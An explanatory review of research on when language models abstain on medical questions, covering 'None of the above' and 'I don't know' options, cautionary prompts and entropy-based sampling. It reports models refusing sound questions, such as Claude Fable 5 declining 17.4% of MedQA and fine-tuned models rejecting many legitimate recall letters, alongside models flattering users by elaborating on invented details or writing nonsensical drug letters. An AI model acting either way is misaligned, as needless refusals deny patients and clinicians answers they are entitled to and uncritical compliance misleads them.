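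GPT-5.2 saw the same cases and wrong choices each time, so it must have accepted answers under one wording of the abstention option that it would have rejected under another. Developers who add such an option therefore can't assume that every polite way of declining will work equally well.

The models may also have made fewer errors than the low rates suggest. In Bedi's study, a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct for only 68 of 100 altered questions, and Guo and colleagues describe no such check. The question in the JAMA cases is "What would you do next?", and another listed step may be reasonable when the best one is missing. If a third of the altered cases still had a defensible answer, even a perfect model would choose "None of the above" only two-thirds of the time.

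### The "humility deficit"

Guo and colleagues call the gap between two success rates the humility deficit:

humility deficit = share of right answers chosen when present − share of abstentions when the right answer is absent.

On the JAMA cases with three wrong answers, some of the models compared as follows. Abstention here means choosing "None of the above".

| Model | Right answer chosen | Abstained when it was absent | Deficit in points |
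|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

The name is misleading for weak models. Llama 3.2 1B has almost no deficit because both of its rates are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The deficit can never exceed a model's accuracy, so a model with low accuracy will look humble by this measure regardless of how it answers.

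This also weakens the claim that the deficit grows with model size. It grows in the Llama and Gemma families but hardly changes in Qwen3, and it is smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy and the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in the results for "None of the above", it abstained more often on the JAMA cases than any other model.

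However, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the JAMA cases fell from 90.0% to 78.5% as the number of wrong answer choices rose from one to three, and its abstention rate fell from 83.8% to 50.7%. Each added choice gave the model another chance to find a plausible answer.

### Offering "None of the above" and "I don't know" together

Next, Guo and colleagues offered "None of the above" beside three wrong answers and added "I don't know" as a fifth choice. They told models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out the listed answers, and "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to make a diagnosis.

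| Question set | Chose "I don't know" | Chose a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 8% | 63% |
| MedQA | 9% | 52% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 5% | 71% |

These figures are averages over the 17 models. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, and GPT-4o less than 3%. The instruction explained exactly when to choose it, so a missing explanation can't be why the models rarely did, though it could be in MedAbstain.

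Adding "I don't know" gives models another way to express doubt, so they should choose wrong answers, "None of the above" or both less often. Only four of the 17 models shifted in this way on the JAMA cases. Some of the others made fewer errors but chose "None of the above" more often, which was safer but odd. The rest, including GPT-5.2, made more errors.

According to the abstract, simply including "I don't know" increases wrong answers, but the effect was inconsistent. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. With step-by-step reasoning, they fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. The model answered only 400 questions per set with random sampling on, so changes of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

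The larger changes were in four small models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B. When "I don't know" was available, their wrong answers on MedMCQA and MedQA rose by 10 to 30 points with step-by-step reasoning but fell sharply without that reasoning. Adding an abstention option can therefore increase wrong answers in some models and formats, so a developer should count wrong answers before and after adding one, not just how often the model uses it.

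### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models did not reliably abstain more often in either study. In MedAbstain, abstention on the original MedQA questions rose from 8.9% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 38.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model, then fell to 13.1% in the 14-billion-parameter model. The newer Qwen3 family showed no steady trend either.

The studies differ more on step-by-step reasoning. Machcha and colleagues found that prompting for it made almost no difference to accuracy or abstention. But they asked models to explain their reasoning and then told them they only needed to output the option, and the set-up called for a single answer token, so many models may have written no reasoning at all. That would fit the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 70.8% with the step-by-step prompt and 71.1% without it.

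In CLEAR, models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. When the choices included three wrong answers, this raised the average rate of choosing "None of the above" by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. Most of the humility deficit therefore remained. Average accuracy barely changed on MedMCQA and MedQA and fell by 2 points on the JAMA cases. Unusually, GPT-5.2 lost 10 to 13 points of accuracy on every set.

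Models trained to reason may respond differently from models prompted to reason. In MedAbstain, Machcha and colleagues switched the built-in thinking mode of Qwen models on and off. Thinking slightly raised accuracy and usually lowered abstention. When the original MedQA questions included an option to abstain, Qwen3-14B chose it on 11.9% of questions with thinking and 21.8% without. In Bedi's experiment, by contrast, the two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the best at rejecting the listed answers when all of them were wrong.

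### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A model can become more uncertain without changing its answer, as in the chlamydia example. MedAbstain's main result is about the probabilities behind a model's choice, while CLEAR's is about the choice itself. When MedAbstain did record choices, models rarely chose to abstain, much as in CLEAR. GPT-4o never abstained, and recall in the human check was 13%.

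The studies also gave models different reasons to abstain. In MedAbstain, the right answer was still on the list but a fact was missing, so the appropriate choice was "I don't know". In CLEAR, the facts were complete but the right answer was not listed, so the appropriate choice was "None of the above". A model could handle one situation well and the other poorly. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), which reanalyses Griot's test with GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5, similarly treats recognising a missing answer, detecting an unknowable one and abstaining as separate abilities.

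A direct comparison would use three versions of each question, one missing a fact, one missing the right answer and one unchanged, and record both the probability the model gives each answer and the answer it chooses. For now, MedAbstain's finding that adding an "I don't know" option increases uncertainty is not evidence that the option makes answers safer. CLEAR is better evidence of how models behave, though its rates depend on how many of the altered questions had no acceptable answer.

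### Tests on later models

Du, Zhao and colleagues came close to such a comparison in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (October 2026). They tested 23 models on clinical questions, including Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.6 and the clinical model MedGemma-27B. In one test they replaced the right answer with "none of the above", and in another they kept it and added an option to abstain. Most of the models, including the most accurate, had trouble with both. All of them had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

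In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tested newer general-purpose models, but mostly on mathematics. They removed the right answer from 1,118 questions and told models to abstain if no listed option was valid. GPT-5 still chose a wrong answer 11.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% of the time, although both had scored above 96% on the original questions. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong answer 46.5% of the time.

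The humility deficit does not distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to reject the list, so they also looked only at questions that each model had answered correctly in every run before they removed the correct answer. On those questions, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt told it to abstain if uncertain, but only 9.1% when the prompt mentioned that there might be no valid option. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 21.5% and 12.8%. All six models in this comparison improved with the more specific instruction.

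At least for missing answers in mathematics, this is evidence against Guo and colleagues' view that the deficit is an inherent bias that prompting can't easily fix. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer had little effect, but the penalty was usually too mild to be a strong test of whether models respond to penalties. A right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one usually lost 1, so a model with more than a 20% chance of being right should still have answered.

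Models also still give wrong answers at high rates in some recent medical tests. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 54% of the unanswerable questions in a medical set with images, the lowest rate of any model tested.

The strongest models of late 2026 seldom decline ordinary clinical questions. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on 137 questions about Australian clinical policy. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each declined 0.7% of the questions, but GPT-6 Astra got 7.3% wrong and Claude Opus 5 got 16.1% wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4%, though an unrecorded prompt may account for some of that.

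The opposite happened in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test on Arctic science, where ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions even though the right answer was available. Replacing that answer with a wrong one raised its abstention rate by only 11.1 percentage points. A model's overall abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of whether it abstains when it should, and a rate from one test may not hold on another.

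Refusals can distort these rates too. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the MedQA test set. Counting refusals, it missed 258 questions, 215 of which three other models all answered correctly. Most of the refusals were therefore unrelated to difficulty, so counting them as "I don't know" answers would make the model look far more aware of its limits than it was.

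### Open conversation has no list of answers

MedAbstain and CLEAR use fixed answer choices, so neither shows what a model does when a patient describes symptoms in a chat. Without a list of options to pick from or reject, the model can ask how long the pain has lasted, give advice that depends on the answer, or name a likely cause and say how sure it is.

The low rate at which models chose "I need assistance" is especially hard to generalize to chats with patients. On an exam question, it's unclear who would provide the assistance, but in a chat the model can tell the patient to see a doctor. Recent models do that readily, and in the psychiatric triage test almost all of their errors overstated the urgency of the case.

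In July 2026, Afrasyab (2026) tested four models in open conversation for *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. He deleted the second half of the patient's last message in 50 health conversations and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An appropriate reply would acknowledge the gap, express doubt or ask a question. In a sample of 50 replies, one independent clinician judged 52% appropriate and another judged 70% appropriate. Four AI judges were more lenient than the first clinician, rating 66% to 84% appropriate.

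These rates are far above the 5% to 9% of choices that went to "I don't know" in CLEAR, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 distinct messages in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word, which makes it obvious that something is missing. A patient who forgets to mention a medicine gives the model no such clue. Afrasyab also judged that 14 of the 33 messages, including some cut off mid-word, could still be answered as they stood.

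## Instructions to admit uncertainty in free-text clinical answers

Models seldom pick "I don't know" from a list of answers, but people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot get free-text answers. A developer can add a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to admit doubt, question details in the user's message or refuse requests that make no sense. Such instructions can have a large effect. With a cautionary prompt, GPT-5 accepted an invented medical detail less than 8% of the time, down from 65%. GPT-4o fulfilled every request in a set of illogical drug requests, but refused 94% of them when given two short hints.

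Researchers have mostly tested instructions to admit uncertainty on flawed questions only. Models given these instructions made fewer confident errors, but the results seldom show how often the same instructions would make a model doubt or refuse a sound question.

### Three situations that call for holding back

A model may need to withhold a definite answer because it lacks the knowledge, the case lacks information or the question contains something false. The best reply differs in each situation.

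| Situation | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | The dose of a drug that came out after the model's training | Say "I don't know" and name a source that would |
| The case lacks information | How much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight stated | Ask for the dog's weight |
| The question contains something false | Why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen | Point out that they are the same drug |

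The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), and the painkiller example from *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Taken literally, an instruction such as "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" covers only missing knowledge. It doesn't apply to the dog example, because the model knows how to calculate a dose from a weight, or to the painkiller example, because the model knows that the two names mean the same drug. A developer who wants the model to hold back in all three situations has to describe each of them in the instruction.

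A model may not be able to distinguish a made-up syndrome from a real one that hardly appears in its training data, since it has few facts to connect with either name. In both cases it could reasonably reply that it doesn't recognise the term and ask the user to check it.

Researchers have studied the three situations unevenly. Kalai and colleagues tested missing knowledge with SimpleQA, but not in medicine. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted their questions into six scenarios, including false premises, missing context and questions that nobody can answer yet. They mostly labelled questions as unanswerable for every model, so their test is of little use for studying questions that one model can answer and another can't. The medical experiments on free text deal with false details and missing information.

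### Invented details in patient cases

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) used 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Each had a short and a long version with the same medical content. The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining what the made-up condition does to the body.

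Six models answered under three conditions: default settings, an added cautionary prompt, and a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero it always chooses the most likely one.

The cautionary prompt was a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. This differs from telling a model to admit ignorance, because it casts doubt on the user's text, not on the model's own knowledge.

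Later in 2025, some of the same researchers repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) inserted one invented detail into otherwise standard cases. The table shows how often the models went along with the invented details in each study. The third row is derived from the first two.

| | Default settings | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|
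| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| Average of the other five | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-5 (follow-up) | 65% | 7.67% |

The prompt helped, but the five models other than GPT-4o still elaborated on the invented detail in almost half of the cases. The average error rate fell by a third, and GPT-4o's by 57%, although one of the researchers says in the press release that errors were cut "nearly in half". Medical Economics (2025) identifies the worst of the six, which had a rate above 80% by default, as a distilled version of DeepSeek, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one.

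Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement. This setting removes randomness, so the model gives its most likely reply more reliably, even when that reply is wrong. The most likely reply may be one that treats everything in the case as true, because exam questions and published case reports rarely contain made-up tests, and training on them would include few examples.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default and much better with the prompt. Judging by the published descriptions, the prompt contained no medical facts, so GPT-5 must already have had some basis for avoiding most of the inventions it accepted by default. The default rate therefore seems to be a better measure of how readily a model accepts the user's text than of what it knows. GPT-5's default rate may be slightly inflated, because the follow-up counted replies that "adopted or elaborated on" the invention,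 while the original study's rule mentions only elaboration.

The original study couldn't measure whether the prompt worsened answers to cases without invented details, because every case contained one. Its 5,400 replies came from 300 cases × 6 models × 3 conditions, with no other cases included. The GPT-5 result has the same limitation, since the reported rates also come from cases with an invented detail. A model that questioned every unusual term, real or not, would have scored very well in either study.

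The scoring also combines replies that would affect a patient differently. A model avoids a hallucination if it points out that the test doesn't exist, silently ignores the test and discusses the rest of the case, or refuses to discuss the case. Ignoring the term is risky when it is a typing error. If a nurse misspells troponin, a blood test for heart damage, the model should ask about the word. The fall from 66% to 44% is good evidence of fewer confident errors, but any mixture of the three replies could account for it.

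Some elaborations are more dangerous than others. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. A plain hallucination rate counts every error equally, so they sorted the errors by likely consequences. A clinician who follows an invented treatment protocol may harm someone, while an invented citation mostly wastes time.

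Models can also pick up false claims from documents that look trustworthy. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine models and more than a million prompts, in which models repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. A hospital that feeds patient records to a model can't rely on users to notice such errors, so putting a caution in the system prompt makes more sense than expecting users to type one each time.

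### Requests that contradict what the model knows

In the cases with invented details, a wrong reply could come from a lack of knowledge or from relying too much on what the user said. Chen and colleagues largely ruled out a lack of knowledge by using 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare, each with one brand name and one generic name. Their earlier work had shown that all five models could match the two names almost perfectly.

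The researchers then asked the models for a persuasive letter telling people that one version of a drug had new side effects and that they should take the other instead. The two versions are the same drug under different names, so the advice makes no sense unless one manufacturer has shipped a bad batch. The researchers later used real recalls as examples of sound requests. The models were GPT-4 from June 2023, GPT-4o from May 2024, GPT-4o-mini from July 2024 and two sizes of Llama 3.

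Each model received the request in four forms: on its own, with explicit permission to refuse, with a hint to recall how the brand and generic names are related, and with both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the replies by whether they fulfilled the request and whether they explained the flaw in it. In a sample of 50 replies, its labels matched those of human reviewers 98% of the time.

| Model | Refusals out of 50, request alone | With permission to refuse | With permission and recall hint |
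|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 32 | 47, with the right reason |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 31 | 47, with the right reason |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | – | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | little change | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | little change | 33 without the right reason |

The first column shows that a model can contradict a fact it has learned. All three OpenAI models wrote every letter requested. Telling the models they could refuse changed about 60% of the replies from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although the instruction contained no information about drugs. It made little difference to the Llama models.

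With the combined prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer confident errors and didn't just refuse more often. In 47 of 50 replies, they declined the request and correctly identified its flaw, explaining that the two names refer to the same drug. In Llama 3 8B, however, refusals without a correct explanation rose from 1 to 33, which looks more like a general tendency to refuse. A patient who receives such a reply avoids the false letter but doesn't learn that the two medicines are the same, and might take both and double the dose.

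The recall hint is hard to use outside an experiment because it directs the model to the exact fact that exposes the error, and a developer can't know in advance which fact each user will get wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. Their paper is also unclear about how much the hint revealed. In the methods section, they write that they told the model to recall the relationship between the names, but in the discussion they write that they explicitly told the models the names referred to the same drug. If they did, the 94% refusal rate partly measures whether a model can use a fact in its prompt. The result for permission alone is a better guide to what a general instruction might do.

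The study checked for needless refusals, but not with these prompts. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 good replies that larger models had written under the combined prompt. They then gave the trained models 20 requests that deserved an answer, including letters about real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. The researchers conclude that training did not lead to over-rejection, since the models largely complied and gave reasons when they refused. But refusing a quarter or two-fifths of sound requests is a considerable drawback in a product that has to send out recall notices. The figures are also very uncertain because there were only 20 requests, and 5 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

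These refusals don't show how the prompts themselves would have affected replies to the same 20 requests. They are a reason to test this, though, because the training examples came from replies to the combined prompt.

### Missing information and the effect of reasoning training

A warning about inaccurate information may not help when a patient leaves out an important fact, because nothing the patient wrote is false. *AbstentionBench* covers this situation and many others. Kirichenko and colleagues, mostly at Meta, combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. They tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed ignorance or doubt, added caveats, or pointed out what made the question unanswerable. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to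 classify the replies, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. On one set of questions with no known answer, recall was almost perfect. On MediQ, a medical set in which the model sees only part of the patient's information, it was close to zero, so the models almost always answered despite the missing information. Larger models did no better on average across the 20 sets. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect.

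Newer models may do better in conversation, judging by Afrasyab's test, but the test used cut-off messages, which made missing information easier to notice than it is in an exam case.

Training models to reason reduced their abstention by 24% on average. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training focuses on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention either stayed the same or fell, depending on the question set. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

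The reasoning models often invented the missing information. In the dog's case, that would mean assuming a weight and calculating an exact dose from it. This error is harder to notice than a vague reply because the arithmetic is correct.

Sometimes the written reasoning expressed doubt but the final answer did not. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't reflect this. In those cases, an instruction to admit uncertainty in the final answer could help because the model has already detected the problem. Checking the reasoning for doubt is an imperfect substitute. Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting such doubt also produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to stop and criticise itself.

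Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning training reduces abstention because its reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers, rewards right answers and gives the model no reason to decline. They found some support in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention dropped after the stage that used this kind of reinforcement learning. On questions with missing context, however, it had already dropped sharply at an earlier stage, when the model learned from example replies. The researchers suggest that those examples included too few incomplete questions. If so, reasoning training worsens an existing weakness but doesn't create it.

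A system prompt describing when a model should abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly. This is better evidence than a higher abstention rate alone, because the benchmark also includes answerable questions. But the gain was measured across the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show that the prompt fixed the near-zero result on MediQ. The researchers doubt that a prompt can give a model the ability to reason about uncertainty. Some of the gain may also come from added caveats, since a definite answer followed by a warning could count as an abstention.

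### The cost on sound questions

Needless abstention can increase even when precision stays the same. Suppose a model abstains on 40 of 100 unanswerable questions and 4 of 100 answerable ones. Then 40 of its 44 abstentions are correct, a precision of 91%. If a new prompt doubles both numbers, to 80 and 8, precision is still 91%, but the model now abstains on twice as many answerable questions.

This matters more in a clinic, where most questions have an answer. If only 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the rates stay the same, the prompt adds 20 appropriate abstentions (from 20 to 40) and 38 needless ones (from 38 to 76). Developers should therefore check the share of answerable questions that the model declines, as well as precision.

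The same reasoning gives a limit on how much needless refusal a cautionary prompt may cause before it does more harm than good. Let *f* be the share of questions that contain something false, *d* the amount by which the prompt lowers the rate of confident errors on those questions, and *c* the amount by which it raises refusals of sound ones. If a confident error costs λ points and a lost right answer costs 1, as in the penalised scores, the prompt is worthwhile when

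λ × *f* × *d* > (1 − *f*) × *c*.

For GPT-5, *d* was about 57 percentage points. If 2% of questions contain a false detail and λ = 3, the prompt does more good than harm as long as refusals of sound questions (*c*) rise by less than 3.5 points. For GPT-4o, where *d* was 30 points, the limit is 1.8 points. If 20% of questions contain a false detail, GPT-5's limit rises to 43 points. The 2% and 20% are assumptions, and neither study of invented details measured *c*. A prompt that performs well on 300 flawed cases could therefore help in a service whose users are often misinformed but do harm in one where they seldom are.

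The formula is too strict for free text in one respect, because a model can express doubt without withholding its answer. If a reply explains the patient's other results and adds "I don't recognise this test, so please check its name", and the test turns out to be real, the reader loses a few seconds, whereas a refusal to discuss the case would leave them with no answer. An instruction to flag doubts and answer the rest should therefore lose less useful information than one that only permits refusal, although none of these experiments compared the two.

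*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which a Mount Sinai-led team gave 20 models 601 cases with potentially unsafe instructions. The models chose among harmful and safe actions, so the study did not test free-text answers. Reminders to verify or escalate lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, apparently an earlier version of the study, gives the reminder's wording as "verify or escalate if unsafe" and describes the cases as involving safety or ethical dilemmas.

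The instruction asks the model to escalate only if something is unsafe. A set of dilemmas can't show how often the reminder would make a model escalate a routine order, so it is unclear whether models respected that condition. In about a fifth of the groups of ten matched runs, the model's choices fell into more than one category, and some groups included both safe and harmful choices.

Some models refuse many sound medical questions even without a cautionary prompt, as Claude Fable 5 did on MedQA. Telling such a model to be careful may have a very different effect from telling GPT-4o, which wrote all 50 of the absurd drug letters.

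Measuring how often the prompt makes a model doubt real tests would take little extra work. The experimenter could pair each case containing an invented test with one in which the test is real but rare, then count how often the model flags each kind as doubtful. If GPT-5 with the prompt flags 90% of the invented tests and 5% of the rare ones, it can tell them apart. If it flags 90% of both, the prompt has only made it flag unfamiliar words, and patients with rare diseases would be the first to get worse answers.

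## Deciding when to abstain by sampling or training instead of prompting

An instruction to admit uncertainty depends on the model estimating, as it writes, whether its answer is likely to be right. This often fails on medical exam questions. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the 1,273 MedQA test questions with "I don't know" as a fifth choice. Under the harshest scoring rule given in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 100, so answering made sense only if the chance of being right was above 99%. No model ever abstained, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) likewise found that uncertainty cues in the prompt did little to reduce overconfidence on medical questions.

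Newer models may respond better to prompting, as four leading models did when Kalai and colleagues stated penalties on general-knowledge questions in February 2026. But a developer can also avoid relying on the prompt, either by asking the model the same question several times and abstaining if the answers disagree, or by training the model with a reward for abstaining. Both methods can reduce errors, but sampling misses mistakes that a model makes every time, and training has led small models to withhold many right answers.

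### Turning disagreement into a number

A model's answers vary between runs, but if it has a strong basis for one answer, it should give that answer nearly every time. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that give answer *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ × log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose an experimenter asks ten times about the man with pain on urination. If all ten answers are chlamydia, the only share is 1, and

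*H* = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0.

If six answers are chlamydia and four are *Treponema*,

*H* = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97.

An even split between two answers gives 1, and an even split among four gives 2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would answer after a 10–0 or 9–1 split (0.47) and abstain after an 8–2 split (0.72) or a 6–4 split. Self-consistency, a common technique, also samples several answers but takes a majority vote, so it would answer chlamydia in both examples and ignore the four different answers.

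Free-text replies can give the same answer in different words, such as "chlamydia" and "a *Chlamydia trachomatis* infection". The experimenter therefore groups replies that imply each other before computing the entropy of the groups, which is known as semantic entropy.

This works with closed commercial models because it needs only their replies. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times. With the stricter of two cut-offs, GPT-4o answered 334 questions and its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%. GPT-4.1 answered 499, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to about 68%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, but the results for the two image collections combine to 68.3%.) Even this cut-off was fairly loose. It was 0.3 with base-10 logarithms,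 or almost exactly 1 on the scale above, so a question whose replies split 6–4 would still have been answered.

### Disagreement compared with more elaborate prompts

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues compared prompting with sampling in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, posted in August 2026. They registered their plan before running the study, which covered 12 prompting techniques, five medical question sets and seven open-weight models.

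The techniques ranged from answering directly to checking the answer in several passes. The abstract does not name them, so it is unclear whether they included a role prompt. They differ in how much deliberation they require, which a role prompt doesn't specify, so the results are not direct evidence about the effects of role prompts.

More deliberation did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy was significantly better than the baseline in 52 of 176 comparisons across four of the models, and significantly worse in 54. The best technique raised it by 2.9 points, while checking in several passes lowered it by 1.5 points on average. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) also found that the accuracy of the clinical model MedGemma fell by 5.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

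Eryılmaz and colleagues also sampled ten direct answers to each question. A majority vote changed accuracy by only 0.15 points, but disagreement among the ten answers helped to identify wrong ones. They measured how well it did so with the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance level). The last column shows how much accuracy rose when the models abstained on the least certain half of the questions and answered the rest.

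| Question set | AUROC | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.69 | 10.3 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 | 4.9 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 | 4.3 |

All four gains were larger than those from abstaining at random, but the models also withheld many right answers. Because the answered and withheld halves are equal in size, a gain of 10.2 points on one means an equal loss on the other. If a model is right 80% of the time overall, 90.2% of the answers it gives on LongHealth will be right, and so will 69.8% of those it withholds. About 30% of its abstentions then prevent an error, slightly more than the 25% needed to raise the score at λ = 3. The same calculation for MIMIC-IV-ED gives 24%, slightly too few.

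### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling can catch an error only if the model makes it inconsistently. If a model has learned from its training data that *Treponema* causes the man's symptoms, it may give that answer all ten times. The entropy is then 0, just as it would be if all ten answers were right.

This explains much of the variation in the table. On LongHealth, the models' self-agreement rate was 0.94 when they were right and 0.77 when they were wrong. On MIMIC-IV-ED, the rates were 0.83 and 0.79, so wrong answers were almost as consistent as right ones.

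Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, counted such errors in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model gave the same answer all eight times to 746 MedQA questions (59% of the set), and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, it gave the same answer every time to 29%, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong. Agreement was therefore less reliable on the harder set. Wienholt and colleagues found the same problem in a larger model, GPT-4.1, which correctly answered only 12.8% of the questions about what was abnormal in an image. Of the 31 answers that passed the stricter cut-off, 28 were wrong.

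Asking the question in a different way can expose some repeated errors. A model may favour an option because of its position in the list, and if the order stays fixed, its samples can agree even when it doesn't know the answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan shuffled the options, MedGemma changed its choice 59.1% of the time. Shuffling the options before each sample makes this kind of error show up as disagreement between samples.

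Wang and colleagues used a more demanding check. When all eight answers agreed, their system searched for documents that supported a different answer and asked the model eight more times with those documents in the prompt. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the unanimous answer was wrong, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% where it was right. On MedQA, telling the model to play devil's advocate without any documents changed none of the 746 majority answers, so the documents caused the changes.

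The check still missed most repeated errors. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than six to one among the 746, so even at those rates the check would flag 14 to 27 wrong answers and about 21 to 36 right ones. A combined score, which also measured whether the eight written explanations supported one another, let the system answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%. The check took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds to generate the original answers. Wang and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions and models with about 8 billion parameters.

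### Differences between medical specialties

A cut-off for abstaining that works in one specialty may fail in another. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026), presented at the EACL conference in March, compared measures of uncertainty on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. It tested ten open models, including general-purpose, clinical and reasoning models, and three OpenAI models for semantic entropy only. Each model answered each question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. Semantic entropy was the best measure overall, better than the probabilities models gave to their own words or asking a model how certain it was. But it worked better in some specialties than in others, including for GPT-4.1.

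| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.90 |
| Gastroenterology | 90.1% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.50 |

GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate in cardiology and gastroenterology, but disagreement was a much better indicator of its errors in cardiology. The exact AUROC figures are uncertain because the model made few errors, about 15 on the 145 cardiology questions and 6 or 7 on the 106 clinical psychology questions.

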